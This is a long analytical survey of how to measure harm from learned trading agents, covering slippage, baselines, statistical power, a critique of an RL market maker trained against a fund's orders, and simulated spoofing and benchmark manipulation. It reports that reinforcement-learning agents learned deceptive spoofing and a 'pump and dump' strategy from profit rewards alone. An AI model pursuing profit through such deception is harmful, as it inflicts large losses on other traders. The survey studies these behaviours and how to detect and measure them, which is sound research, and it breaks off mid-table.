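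An agent's measured gain can change with how long after the trade it is measured. An agent that sells to a fund at 100.02 may look 2 cents ahead after one second but 4 cents behind after five minutes, when the fund's later purchases have pushed the mid price to 100.06. US reports used a single five-minute interval for years. Law360's *SEC Amendments May Launch New Execution Disclosure Era* lists the replacements as 50 milliseconds, one second, 15 seconds, one minute and five minutes. A Federal Register notice (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the compliance date.

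Neither spread is a good measure of harm to a large order. Van Kervel and Menkveld point out that a small investor benefits from a narrow spread, while an institution cares about how far the price moves over its whole order. Suppose a fund buys three equal slices while the mid price goes from 100.00 to 100.05 to 100.10, at an effective cost of 2 cents above the mid each time. It pays 100.07 on average, a slippage of 7 basis points from the starting mid price. If an agent halves the distance to the ask but buys alongside the fund, so that the mid price goes from 100.00 to 100.08 to 100.16, the effective cost falls to 1 cent but the slippage rises to 9 basis points.

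### What slippage leaves out

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the order. Hasbrouck reports that when the price moves against an order, money managers often blame leaks or traders who buy ahead of them. But other funds may have watched the same indicators and had the same idea. *David vs Goliath (You against the Markets)* (2016) tries to split shortfall into price jumps from the trader's own orders and movements caused by everyone else. This helps a fund judge its own trading, but it groups price movements caused by a predatory agent with those caused by news.

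*Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* reduces the effect of price drift by measuring a purchase and a sale of 100 contracts each over the same window and from the same arrival price. If the market rises by ten cents on its own halfway through, the purchase looks worse and the sale looks better by similar amounts, so the drift largely cancels in the average.

The fund's price can also be compared with VWAP, the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the market during the order. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) uses VWAP as a second benchmark because the arrival price reflects only a single moment. Comparing with VWAP removes drift from the measurement, but it can also remove the harm. If an agent raises every price in the window by five cents, the fund's average price and VWAP both rise by five cents, so the difference between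 them stays the same. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* argues that no one measure suits every purpose, and that shortfall is for measuring the trading costs of an investment strategy while VWAP is for measuring the quality of execution.

Slippage also measures the result for only one trader. In the invented order book, the program that offered better prices saved the fund 3 dollars and cost the market maker 12, but the fund's slippage would show only the saving.

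Slippage also doesn't measure the benefit of finishing sooner. A fund that finishes in ten minutes with 7 basis points of slippage may be better off than one that takes all day with 5, because it spends less time exposed to bad news. The seller in the Grossman and Miller example ended up 9 dollars better off despite its slippage.

Some people bear losses without trading. If a lender values collateral at the market price, a sudden fall in that price may force a borrower to repay a loan.

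### Why welfare needs private values

Welfare figures are supposed to include everyone, but surplus depends on what the asset is worth to each trader, which an exchange does not record. If a trader buys 300 shares at 100.04 that are worth 100.05 each to them, the surplus is 3 dollars, and if the shares are worth 101 each, it is 288 dollars. If an agent raises the price to 100.06, the first buyer stays away and loses the 3 dollars, while the second still buys and pays 6 dollars more. Trading records could show that a purchase had disappeared, but not what it would have been worth to the buyer.

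*Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) studies welfare in the laboratory partly because researchers cannot observe investors' preferences in market data. Field studies therefore commonly use trading volume, liquidity and price accuracy as proxies for welfare. In an experiment, researchers set what the asset is worth to each participant, so they can add up the gains directly.

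Simulations can also measure surplus if their designers give the background traders private values, though the size of any welfare effect then depends on the values they chose. Many order-book simulators don't include private values. In the simulator Jafree and colleagues use, background orders come from a statistical process in which each order makes further orders more likely. These orders don't represent investors with a reason to want the shares, so researchers can measure cash and slippage but not surplus. They can't use cash alone to tell whether total surplus changed, because trading profits sum to zero before fees whatever the agent does.

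### The total and its parts

Suppose every party's payoff is available, once with the agent in the market and once in some baseline. Then

change in total = change in the agent's payoff + sum of the changes in everyone else's payoffs.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to score language models that run competing simulated companies. The identity always holds, but the total covers only the parties the researchers counted. *CEO Arena* adds up the companies' returns and leaves out their customers' welfare, so a price war would show up as a loss even if customers gained more than the companies lost.

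The terms must also be in the same unit. Jafree and colleagues report their market maker's performance as a Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by the variability of returns, and the fund's costs in basis points, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A Sharpe ratio can also rise while profit falls. If average profit drops from 10 dollars to 8 and the standard deviation from 10 dollars to 2, the ratio rises from 1 to 4. Basis points can mislead too when two parties trade different amounts, since 7.05 basis points is 21.15 dollars on a 30,000-dollar order and 2,115 dollars on a 3-million-dollar one. Money per episode, where an episode is one run of the simulated market, can be compared across all parties.

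### Three baselines

A change in payoff has to be measured against a baseline, and the obvious one is the same market without the agent. Researchers can also replace the agent with an untrained copy or a program that follows fixed rules, so that only the trader's behavior differs.

Here are invented payoffs, in dollars per episode, for the same market under each arrangement. The fund's order is for $30,000, and completing it is worth $60 more to the fund than the shares cost at the arrival price. Its payoff is therefore $60 minus its slippage in dollars.

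| In the agent's place | Fund's slippage (basis points) | Agent | Fund | Other traders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | | 39 | 36 | 75 |
| Untrained agent | 3 | −20 | 51 | 66 | 97 |
| Fixed-rule agent | 5 | 6 | 45 | 49 | 100 |
| Learned agent | 4 | 14 | 48 | 40 | 102 |

The effect of the learned agent is its row minus one of the others:

| Compared with | Agent | Fund | Other traders | Total |
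|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +14 | +9 | +4 | +27 |
| Untrained agent | +34 | −3 | −26 | +5 |
| Fixed-rule agent | +8 | +3 | −9 | +2 |

Everybody does better with the trained agent in the market than with its place left empty, but everybody else does worse than they would if the agent were untrained. The untrained agent posts offers more or less at random, and other traders profit from its mistakes. Training ends those mistakes, which costs the other traders $26 and the fund $3.

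All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. An exchange deciding whether to admit a firm should probably use the empty market as its baseline, though this mixes the effect of learning with the effect of having one more trader who posts offers. A simple program might have provided most of the benefit. The fixed-rule baseline isolates what learning adds over ordinary automation. The result depends on which rules the researchers pick, and a badly designed rule makes any learned agent look good. The untrained baseline measures what training changed, but it is the least useful guide to policy because no firm would deliberately trade at random with its own money.

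Researchers can check how much their conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Yan and colleagues compare each model with a fixed-rule manager in the same company, then repeat part of the comparison with a manager that never changes its initial policies. The effect on the companies' combined return has the same sign under both baselines in seven of eight cases.

Researchers must also decide whether the other traders can respond. If the fund keeps buying equal slices, the experiment measures what the agent costs someone who never notices it, which is closer to the agent's first day in the market. If the fund can vary its timing, the experiment is closer to what happens after others have adjusted. The fund may then lose less to the agent but pay more for its uneven slices, and other traders' payoffs will change too. Yan and colleagues let all the rival companies adapt, so their figures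 include the rivals' reactions as well as the direct effect of replacing one manager.

### How many episodes are enough

Slippage varies greatly from one episode to the next because the price wanders while the order is being filled. Suppose its standard deviation is 20 basis points and a study runs 20 episodes with the agent and 20 without. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

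20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 basis points.

With the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 18 basis points, two and a half times the fund's slippage in the example that opened this section. If the agent raised the fund's costs by 5 basis points, the difference would be significant only about one time in eight. Detecting 5 basis points reliably would take about 250 episodes in each group, and detecting 1 basis point would take about 6,300.

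Even if the measured difference in this study were exactly zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −12 to +12 basis points, so finding no significant increase does not show that there was none. To show that an agent is harmless, researchers should first decide how large an increase would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that level. If 2 basis points would matter, this takes nearly 770 episodes in each group, even when the measured difference is zero. Jafree and colleagues tested their trained agent on 20 episodes for purchases and 20 for sales and published the average slippages without error bars, so the 20-basis-point standard deviation used here is an illustration, not an estimate for their market.

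Pairing the episodes can make much smaller differences detectable. A starting number, the seed, determines a simulator's random events. If researchers run each seed once with the agent and once without, both runs face much the same background orders, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the randomness they share. With a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, the standard deviation of the difference is 20 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 9 basis points. Twenty pairs can then detect a difference of about 6 basis points instead of 18.

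The correlation may be much lower in a market that reacts. One additional order from the agent can change which random draw decides the next event, and the two runs soon have little in common. Using a separate random sequence for each part of the market reduces this problem. In *CEO Arena*, each company keeps its own sequence when its manager changes, and both runs use the same market-wide sequences. Yan and colleagues still say that informative confidence intervals would need many more runs than they got from three seeds.

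Pairing is perfect when the market cannot react to the agent, but then the agent cannot affect anyone else. Danait, Zamora and Boier (2026), in *Same Book, Different Fills*, replay Tokyo Stock Exchange data from 2025 for two stocks, with 1,080 matched five-minute episodes for each. They examine the assumption such replays have to make about where cancelled shares were in the queue. When someone cancels 100 of the shares waiting at a price, the data do not show whether those shares were near the front or the back, and another order in the queue moves up only if they were ahead of it.

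Assuming that cancellations come from the front of the queue instead of the back lowered the measured shortfall of waiting orders by 1.010 basis points for one stock and 0.384 for the other. Running more episodes would not show which assumption is right. If a study relies on one of them and finds that an agent costs a fund half a basis point, that figure may be due to the assumption, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

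Testing an agent over more episodes doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Two copies of an agent trained from different seeds may learn different strategies, with one trading ahead of the fund and the other offering it better prices. A thousand episodes with one copy therefore give a precise estimate of that copy's effect but almost no information about another copy's.

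## A market maker trained against a large investor's orders

Jafree and colleagues used a simulated market to try to reproduce a common complaint of large investors. They trained a fast market maker alongside a fund with a large order and told the market maker which way the fund was trading. They expected the market maker to build up shares ahead of the fund's purchases and profit as the price rose. The market maker performed much better while the fund was buying, but the fund's slippage was also much lower, at 0.24 basis points compared with 7.05 without the market maker.

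The agent appears to have exploited the fund without harming it. Whether the experiment supports that conclusion depends on how the simulated market works, what the agent could do in it, and what Jafree and colleagues compared.

### An order book that reacts to trades

The simulator generates twelve kinds of events, six on each side of the book: market orders, limit orders at three depths (inside the spread, at the best price, or further back), and cancellations at the best price or further back. Events arrive at random, but each one changes how likely others are to follow. This is a Hawkes process. Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2025), in *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market*, write the rate of events of kind *i* at time *t* as

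*λ*ᵢ(*t*) = *μ*ᵢ + Σⱼ Σᵤ *α*ᵢⱼ e^(−*γ*ᵢⱼ(*t* − *u*)),

where *u* runs over the times of past events of kind *j*. Here *μ*ᵢ is the rate when nothing has happened recently, *α*ᵢⱼ is how much an event of kind *j* raises it, and *γ*ᵢⱼ is how fast that increase fades.

Suppose there were only purchases, with *μ* = 0.2 a second, *α* = 0.6 and *γ* = 1. One extra purchase raises the rate by 0.6 a second. The increase shrinks to 0.22 after one second and 0.03 after three. On average, the extra purchase directly triggers 0.6 more purchases, those trigger 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1.5 further purchases. With twelve kinds of events there are 144 such influences, so a purchase may also lead other traders to cancel their offers to sell. The price rises once nothing is left at the best ask, so the simulation produces price impact without anyone having to specify it in advance.

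Jafree and colleagues checked this by having the fund buy 1,200 units over 20 minutes. The price rose roughly with the square root of the quantity bought, as it does in real markets, then fell back at about the rate found in earlier studies of real orders.

The background orders react only according to this formula. If the fund keeps buying, more orders arrive, but no simulated trader infers that a fund is buying and changes strategy. The background orders react the same way to the market maker's own orders.

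### The fund and the market maker

The fund trades one unit a second by TWAP, working in 50-second windows. It begins with limit orders, so it sometimes buys at the bid and earns the spread itself. If less than 90 per cent of its limit orders have filled three quarters of the way through a window, it switches to market orders to catch up.

The market maker comes from Jain and colleagues, who treat market making as an impulse control problem, in which the agent chooses when to intervene instead of adjusting its quotes continuously. It uses one neural network to decide whether to act and another to decide what to do. In Jafree and colleagues' tests, the agent gets a chance to act about five times a second. It can post a limit order at the best bid or the best ask, or cancel one, but it can't send market orders or offer a better price than the current best.

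The agent observes its cash, its inventory, the spread, its place in the queue, recent events, and the current rate *λ*ᵢ of every kind of event. A real trader would have to estimate these rates. When Jain and colleagues removed them from what the agent observes, it went from making money to losing it.

The agent's reward is its profit minus a penalty proportional to the square of its inventory, so the penalty for holding six units is nine times the penalty for holding two. The agent also pays a fee of 1 basis point on the value of whatever it holds at the end of an episode, or six cents on six units priced at 100 dollars each. Jain and colleagues added the fee to rule out strategies that rely on unrealistically free trading.

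The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). After each batch of experience, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how far one update can change the policy. With the usual setting, raising an action's probability more than 20 per cent above its old value earns no further reward. Jain and colleagues combine PPO with self-imitation learning, which stores past experience and trains the agent to repeat actions that earned more than its current estimate for that situation. This helps because profitable episodes are rare early in training.

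These choices affect how the agent trades. When Jain and colleagues switched off self-imitation, or cut the inventory penalty to a tenth of its standard value, the agent learned a strategy they labelled "pump and dump", driving the price up and then selling. So the agent's good behavior in the standard version partly reflects a penalty its designers chose.

Jafree and colleagues first tested an "unaware" version of this agent, which had no information about the fund. They then trained an "aware" version with one additional input, which is 1 when the fund is buying, −1 when it is selling and 0 when it is absent. Detecting the order is a large part of the problem for a real trading firm, but the aware agent doesn't have to do it. It has no clock, though, so it can't predict exactly when the next slice is due.

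### The results

Jafree and colleagues used two markets. In the quiet market, background traders exchange 0.55 units a second, so a fund buying one unit a second trades almost twice as much as all of them together. In the busy market, they exchange 22 units a second, and the fund adds about 5 per cent to that volume. The aware agent trained and traded in the busy market, and its results come from 20 episodes with a buying fund and 20 with a selling fund. Each table cell gives the figure for buy orders, then the figure for sell orders.

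| Market and order | Market maker | Fund's slippage (basis points) | Agent's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, one unit a second | None | 7.05 / 10.36 | |
| Busy, before the order starts | Aware | | 39.63 / 38.18 |
| Busy, one unit a second | Aware | 0.24 / 2.31 | 150.43 / −4.96 |
| Quiet, one unit a second | None | 18.68 / 13.92 | |
| Quiet, one unit a second | Unaware | Not measured | −95.89 / −92.33 |
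| Quiet, one unit every 40 seconds | Unaware | −1.04 / 1.63 | 58.74 / 4.44 |

People usually quote a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) for a whole year. If returns in different periods are independent, the average grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. Annualizing a five-minute ratio therefore means multiplying it by the square root of the number of five-minute periods in a year. A US trading year has 19,656 of them, which gives a factor of 140.

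This convention makes modest results look very strong. Jain and colleagues report an annual ratio of 31.54 for their standard agent, which is only 0.22 per five-minute episode if they used this convention. An agent with that episode ratio loses money in about 41 per cent of its episodes if profits follow a normal distribution. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) divides average final wealth by its standard deviation, without annualising, and reports ratios of about 2 to 4 for market makers in an ordinary simulated market. These ratios aren't comparable with the annual figure, so they don't mean that the agents are ten times worse than Jain and colleagues' agent.

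The unaware agent's figures can't serve as a baseline for the aware agent's, because the two agents faced different funds in different markets. Jafree and colleagues tested the unaware agent in the quiet market, where it had trained. To make the fund a realistic size for that market, they cut its order to 8 units over 320 seconds, from 300 units over 300 seconds in the busy market. They also don't report what the 8-unit order cost without any market maker, so readers can't tell whether slippage of −1.04 and 1.63 basis points was an improvement.

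The fund that traded one unit a second in the quiet market would have allowed a proper comparison. Without a market maker, its slippage was 18.68 basis points for purchases and 13.92 for sales, and the unaware agent did very badly against it. Measuring the fund's slippage in those episodes would have shown whether the fund benefits when the market maker loses. The researchers left this out because the agent clearly could not trade effectively against such a fund.

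### Why the fund might have paid less

Jafree and colleagues conclude that the aware agent learned to profit from the fund's predictable buying without necessarily making that buying more expensive. They suggest that the agent may have steadied prices, provided liquidity more efficiently or managed its inventory better. Their figures match the conclusion, since the agent's ratio rose and the fund's measured costs did not. The explanation is less certain, because several other things could have lowered the fund's slippage.

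The baseline has no market maker of this kind. Any trader who adds orders at the best price makes the queue there longer, so it takes more purchases to move the price. A market maker that ignored the signal might therefore have saved the fund just as much money.

The agent's inventory also limits how much it can have helped. After 140 episodes of training, its median inventory was 6 units when the fund was buying, 4 when it was selling and 0 when it was absent. If the agent had absorbed the fund's purchases, its inventory would have fallen well below zero. It was instead slightly higher than when the fund was absent, so the agent must have bought back about as many units as it sold. On balance, the background traders supplied the fund's shares. If the agent helped, it probably did so by smoothing out short gaps between buyers and sellers, or because its own orders triggered more background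 orders.

The fund's order may also have been smaller in the tests with the aware agent. In the baseline, the fund traded for 300 seconds. In these tests, it started 150 seconds into a 300-second episode and still traded one unit a second. If it stopped when the episode ended, it traded only half as much. Jafree and colleagues do not give the quantity, so this is an inference. When impact grows with the square root of the quantity, half the order has about 71 per cent of the full order's average slippage. The appropriate baselines would then be about 5.0 basis points for buying and 7.3 for selling, instead of 7.05 and 10.36. The smaller order would account for roughly a third of the apparent saving.

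Chance could explain some of the rest. The fund follows the same rules whether it buys or sells, but buying cost it 4.8 basis points more than selling in the quiet market and 3.3 basis points less in the busy one. These figures probably contain several basis points of noise, unless the simulator treats buying and selling differently in a way that reverses with trading volume. Jafree and colleagues do not say how many episodes the baseline figures come from, and they give no error bars for any results. They write that slippage did not increase significantly but report no significance test.

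Even with these problems, the results don't suggest that the agent made the fund's trading much more expensive. Slippage was lower for both buying and selling, and halving the order explains only part of the difference. But the agent had few ways to harm the fund. It couldn't send market orders, so it couldn't take the offers the fund was about to buy, as a trader getting ahead of an order normally would. It could get ahead of the fund only by queuing at the bid, or by withdrawing its own offers so that the price rose sooner.

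### Where the agent's profit came from

The agent held more inventory than usual whether the fund was buying or selling, which alone could explain much of the pattern in its Sharpe ratios. Suppose it earns 30 cents per episode from the spread and holds 5 shares priced at about 100 dollars. If the fund's buying raises the price by 10 cents, the agent gains 50 cents on its inventory and makes 80 cents in total. If the fund's selling lowers the price by 10 cents, the agent loses 50 cents on its inventory and 20 cents overall. The agent would appear to have learned to exploit buyers but not sellers, even though it had only held shares.

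This is an inference, since Jafree and colleagues do not separate the agent's profit into its sources. They say that its bias toward holding shares hurt it when the fund was selling, when they had expected it to reduce its inventory. They do not say how much of the profit from buying episodes came from the same bias. The agent held two more units of inventory during purchases, which suggests that it made some use of the signal, but the difference is small.

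More training weakened the pattern. After 246 episodes, the median inventory was 2 units for both buying and selling. Jafree and colleagues judged that this agent was no closer to behaving like a market maker, so they tested the 140-episode version instead. If anything, that choice made the test more likely to find harm, because the earlier version held more shares while the fund was buying. The published results therefore describe one stage of one training run.

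The Sharpe ratios are uncertain. For independent returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about one divided by the square root of the years of data. Twenty periods of 150 seconds add up to 50 minutes, or about one two-thousandth of a trading year, so the standard error of each ratio is about 44. By this estimate, the drop from 38.18 to −4.96 could easily be due to chance. The rise from 39.63 to 150.43 is about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

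That estimate may be too pessimistic. The two ratios from before the order, 39.63 and 38.18, would be this close only about one time in fifty if the noise were that large. Either the noise is smaller than the calculation suggests or the buying and selling episodes shared the same random seeds. But the ratio can change a lot without any fund in the market. Jafree and colleagues measured 129 for the unaware agent trading alone over ten episodes, while Jain and colleagues reported 31.54 for the same base model.

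The profits behind these ratios were probably small. Jain and colleagues found that doubling the fee to 2 basis points cut the agent's ratio from 31.54 to 3.02, and that the agent lost money at 4 basis points. The fee applies only to the inventory left at the end, so the profit in their market can't have been much more than a few basis points of that inventory's value.

The experiment can't show whether the fund lost what the agent gained on its inventory, because the fund's loss would be much too small to detect in twenty episodes. If the agent holds 6 units while the price rises by 10 basis points, it gains 60 basis points of one unit's price. If all of that came from a fund buying 300 units, the fund's slippage would rise by 0.2 basis points.

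The background traders' results are missing too, although the cash identity gives some information about them. If every trade is valued at the fund's arrival price, taken here as 100 dollars, the fund in the baseline pays 21.15 dollars more than its 300 units are worth, and the background traders receive that excess. With the agent present, the fund would pay only 72 cents more than the units are worth for an order of the same size. The background traders and the agent together therefore receive 20.43 dollars less than the background traders did in the baseline. If the agent made a profit by this measure, the background traders' gain fell by more than the fund saved.

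If the fall in slippage is real, the money saved came from someone else. Without private values, nobody can tell whether total surplus changed.

### When learned market makers set the price

A fund that trades by TWAP did much worse in another experiment with learned market makers. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) simulates a market in which a fund must buy 1,000 units over 20 rounds. An informed trader knows what the asset is worth, and several market makers see the total order in each round before they quote. All of them learn by PPO. The price is an average of the market makers' quotes, weighted by how much each is willing to trade.

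Cheridito and colleagues tested the fund's strategies in twelve settings in which the informed trader and the market makers followed simple linear rules with learned coefficients. The asset was worth 1,000 cents. Their shortfall figures imply that a fund buying in equal slices paid, on average, between 5 and 40 per cent more than that. A fund that had learned its strategy together with the other traders usually did worse. In some settings it paid almost exactly 1,500 cents, the highest price the simulator allowed. Cheridito and colleagues attribute this to the other agents adapting to the fund during training.

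They also removed the informed trader. The market makers then faced only a buyer who had to buy, with no risk of trading against someone who knew more than they did, and prices could reach the limit of the permitted range.

One likely reason for the difference is how much control the learned agents have over the price. In Cheridito and colleagues' market, the fund has nobody else to buy from, and the learned agents' quotes set the price. The aware agent trades in a market where 22 units change hands every second, and it can only join a queue at a price that other orders have set. If it withdraws its offers, the fund can buy from somebody else.

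Cheridito and colleagues report standard deviations over 30 episodes, which makes their estimates of the fund's costs easier to judge. But their experiment can't show whether the market makers gained what the fund lost. Each market maker's reward depends on the gap between its own quote and the average price. These rewards always sum to zero across the market makers, however much the fund overpays.

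### Runs that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to find out how the aware agent's training affected the fund is to replace the agent with a different market maker and keep the market, order length and random seeds the same. One candidate is Jain and colleagues' probabilistic agent, which follows fixed rules. It uses the event rates to predict which side of the book the next market order will hit, and adjusts its orders accordingly. It would have to stop using market orders so that it had the same options as the aware agent. If the fund saved as much with this agent, the saving would come from having another market maker, not from what the aware agent had learned about the fund.

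Researchers could also set the trained agent's signal to 0 while the fund was buying, changing nothing else. Any change in slippage would then be the effect of telling the agent about the fund. The agent might behave oddly in a situation it rarely met in training, so it would also be worth training another copy in the busy market without the signal.

To test the inventory explanation, they would only need to divide the agent's profit into two parts. Before fees, and with inventory valued at the mid price,

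profit = spread earned on each trade + sum of (inventory × change in mid price).

The spread earned is the distance between the trade price and the mid price at the time, multiplied by the quantity. If most of the agent's additional profit during the investor's purchases comes from changes in the value of its inventory, it gained mainly by holding shares while the price rose. Researchers could then compare the agent with one that holds six units throughout the order.

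Yang and Xu run a related check on their own market maker, which trains against an adversary that picks difficult market conditions. They test whether it ends episodes with a larger average inventory, long or short, than the agents they compare it with. In the standard market, its final wealth averaged 27.0, compared with 19.8 for an agent trained by an earlier adversarial method, and its average final inventory was closer to zero (−0.15 units compared with −0.54). They find no evidence that it earned more by betting more on the direction of the price. For the aware agent, inventory during the fund's order would matter more than inventory at the end.

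The results of all these runs should include the profits and losses of the agent, the fund and the background traders, with hundreds of paired episodes and several separately trained agents. One version should let the agent send market orders and quote inside the spread. The agent needs these options to buy ahead of the fund in the usual way or to offer the fund a better price than the rest of the market.

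Jafree and colleagues next want to find out what strategy the aware agent uses and whether steady prices are more profitable for it than buying ahead of the fund. They propose giving it a clock and a memory so that it can predict the next slice, and testing it against funds that use other schedules, such as VWAP. If a better agent raises the fund's costs, they plan to develop defenses, such as a fund that pauses when its slippage gets too high.

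As of December 2026, Jafree and colleagues do not appear to have published a revised version or any of this follow-up work, though the experiment's code is public. Later research by others has mostly tried to make market makers more profitable or robust. For example, Acero, Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hawkes-Structured Networks for Market Making*, build a network that learns how quickly the influence of past orders fades. Their agent earns more than standard networks do in simulated Hawkes markets, but these markets contain no fund whose costs the agent could change.

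## Simulated manipulation and who loses from it

Jafree and colleagues' market maker posted orders that other traders could accept. An agent can also profit by spoofing, which means placing orders that it never intends to have filled. A large offer to buy looks like strong demand, so traders who watch the order book may raise their own bids. The agent then sells at the higher price and cancels its offer. The US outlawed spoofing in 2010.

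In simulations of spoofing, the deceived traders lose many times more than the spoofer makes, and most of the money they lose goes to traders who had no part in the deception.

### A market with order-book readers

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, puts a spoofing program into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred are zero-intelligence traders, which bid and offer at random around a private estimate of the share's value. Another 500 are value traders, which trade when the market price differs from their own estimate. The last ten are fast traders, which predict short-term price movements from the order book.

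Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days. The program ran without deception on 200 of them, and the other 960 covered 48 variants of spoofing. The spoofing program made an average of $88,985 a day. Nine of the ten order-book readers lost $267,769 each, while the tenth, which had the fastest connection to the exchange, lost $15,494. Each value trader made $1,011 and each zero-intelligence trader made $3,661. Across all traders, these profits and losses sum to roughly zero, as trading profits must. The readers together lost about $2.4 million a day, and less than 4 per cent of it went to the spoofer.

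Byrd also tested two simpler programs, one honest and one spoofing, in the same market. The next table shows what each class of trader gained or lost when the spoofing program replaced the honest one. The first two columns of figures give the average daily profit per trader, in dollars, and the last gives the change for the whole class.

| | Traders | Honest program | Spoofing program | Change for the class |
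|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | +517 | +48,627 | +48,110 |
| Slower readers | 9 | −1,654 | −158,853 | −1,414,791 |
| Fastest reader | 1 | +1,985 | −14,827 | −16,812 |
| Value traders | 500 | −30 | +531 | +280,500 |
| Zero-intelligence traders | 500 | +55 | +2,261 | +1,103,000 |

Byrd suggests that the other two classes gained because the readers had been exploiting them and no longer could. This can explain only a small part of the gain. With the honest program in the market, the ten readers together lost about $12,900 a day, so as a class they had no profits for the others to recover. The zero-intelligence traders were already making money, and the value traders together were losing only $15,000 a day. More likely, the misled readers bought at inflated prices, usually from ordinary traders and only occasionally from the spoofer.

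Byrd notes that earlier research found spoofing profitable, and infers that it must harm the traders the profit comes from. The simulation supports this, but an estimate of the harm based on the spoofer's profit would have been wrong by a factor of about 30.

The size of the readers' losses depends on the readers never learning. They lose about a hundred times more than usual, then use the same strategy the next day. A real firm would stop using that strategy, so these figures are closer to what a spoofer would cost the readers on its first day than to what it would cost them every day. The figures also count only cash, so they can't show whether the market as a whole lost anything.

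### A learner that found spoofing by itself

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with an agent that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. The agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Nothing in the reward favored deception, but the agent could place and cancel orders, and it learned to spoof. A detector Byrd had trained to recognize spoofing gave the agent an average score of 0.755, compared with 0 for the honest program and 0.842 for the spoofing program.

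US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it trades, and official guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd points out that a firm might therefore not be breaking the law if its agent learned to spoof without anyone intending it to.

The agent's profit was a poor guide to how much harm it did. With fake orders of 1,500 shares, it made $120,997 a day and the ten readers together lost 5.0 million. With orders of 2,500 shares, its profit fell by about half, to $61,764, but the readers' loss rose to 7.0 million. Byrd thinks the agent's occasional very large losses came from fake orders that somebody accidentally accepted. A firm watching only its own profits would eventually choose smaller orders, without considering the readers' losses.

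A restricted version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, so it couldn't spoof. It still made $405 a day on average and lost money on only 5 per cent of days. The agent could therefore learn to trade profitably in this market without deception, though deception earned a few hundred times more.

Byrd tried two methods of discouraging the spoofing while keeping the agent's full range of actions. One reduced the reward for a profitable trade when the detector recognized spoofing in the agent's recent actions. The other made the agent less likely to choose an action that would complete a suspicious sequence. These guided agents made $19,987 and $21,871 a day, about a third of what the unguided agent made with 2,500-share orders. Their detector scores were only 0.072 and 0.043.

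Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the other traders' losses make this doubtful. With the higher-earning guided agent, the ten readers still lost about $768,000 a day, 55 times as much as with the restricted agent. An average detector score of 0.043 could mean that one sequence in 23 was outright spoofing. The agent might also have misled the readers in a way the detector didn't recognize, since Byrd trained the detector on a single hand-written strategy. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only prevent behavior that the detector recognizes. Measuring the readers' losses would be a useful second check because it doesn't require knowing in advance what the deception looks like.

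### Lost surplus without a profit

The model in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) can show whether spoofing reduces traders' total gains, because its traders have private values. It simulates markets of 28 or 65 traders who can choose between two kinds of strategy. One kind ignores the order book and trades at random distances from the trader's own valuation. The other uses recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, then picks the price with the highest expected surplus.

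Wang and Wellman ran each market 20,000 times with a spoofer and 20,000 times without, keeping the traders' strategies, arrival times and private values the same in each pair of runs. The spoofer kept a large fake buy order in the book and never traded. Prices rose, the traders who read the order book lost surplus, and those who ignored it gained. The losses were larger than the gains in every setting where anyone read the book.

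The spoofer made no profit in these runs, so it did not capture the missing surplus, and neither did anyone else. Since prices only divide the surplus, the total must have fallen because some units did not end up with the traders who valued them most. Suppose a seller values a unit at 99 and a buyer values one at 101. They would normally trade, for a combined surplus of 2. If the fake order leads the seller to hold out for 103 and the buyer leaves, that surplus is lost.

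The readers' losses from spoofing stayed below 2 per cent of the best possible total surplus in every setting, and the spoofer's potential profit was smaller still. Wang and Wellman tested a trader that bought at a low price, waited and sold at a higher one, with and without a fake order in between. On average, it made 206.1 with the fake order and 201.8 without it in the smaller market, and 50.5 and 46.3 in the larger one. The fake order added about 4 in each market, and most of the profit came from ordinary trading.

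### Manipulating a benchmark

The traders who lose in these spoofing models could change how they trade, but manipulating a benchmark can harm people who never trade in the market. A benchmark is a published figure that contracts refer to, such as an interest rate or the average price of an asset. LIBOR, a rate based on banks' reports of what they would pay to borrow, determined the interest on more than $300 trillion of loans, and several people were convicted of manipulating it. Regulators have since preferred benchmarks calculated from real trades, but traders can influence those too.

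*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a market for one asset with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark is the session's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). The manipulator has a position outside the market worth 40 times the benchmark, so if the benchmark rises by 10, it gains 400. It can raise the benchmark by bidding above its own valuation of the asset. With a position of −40, it gains when the benchmark falls, so it offers to sell below that valuation.

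The abstract reports that manipulation increases the "total surplus of all market participants who are trading" but reduces the aggregate market surplus. These statements look contradictory, but the two totals include different things:

- Market surplus is what the ordinary traders and the manipulator gain from trading the asset, including their private values. It leaves out the manipulator's benchmark position.
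- Total surplus is market surplus plus the payoff from the manipulator's benchmark position. It leaves out whoever holds the opposite position.

Some invented figures show how one can rise while the other falls. Suppose the manipulator raises the benchmark by 10 and loses 150 on its trades, and the ordinary traders gain 100 of that 150.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Manipulator's trading | −150 |
| Ordinary traders | +100 |
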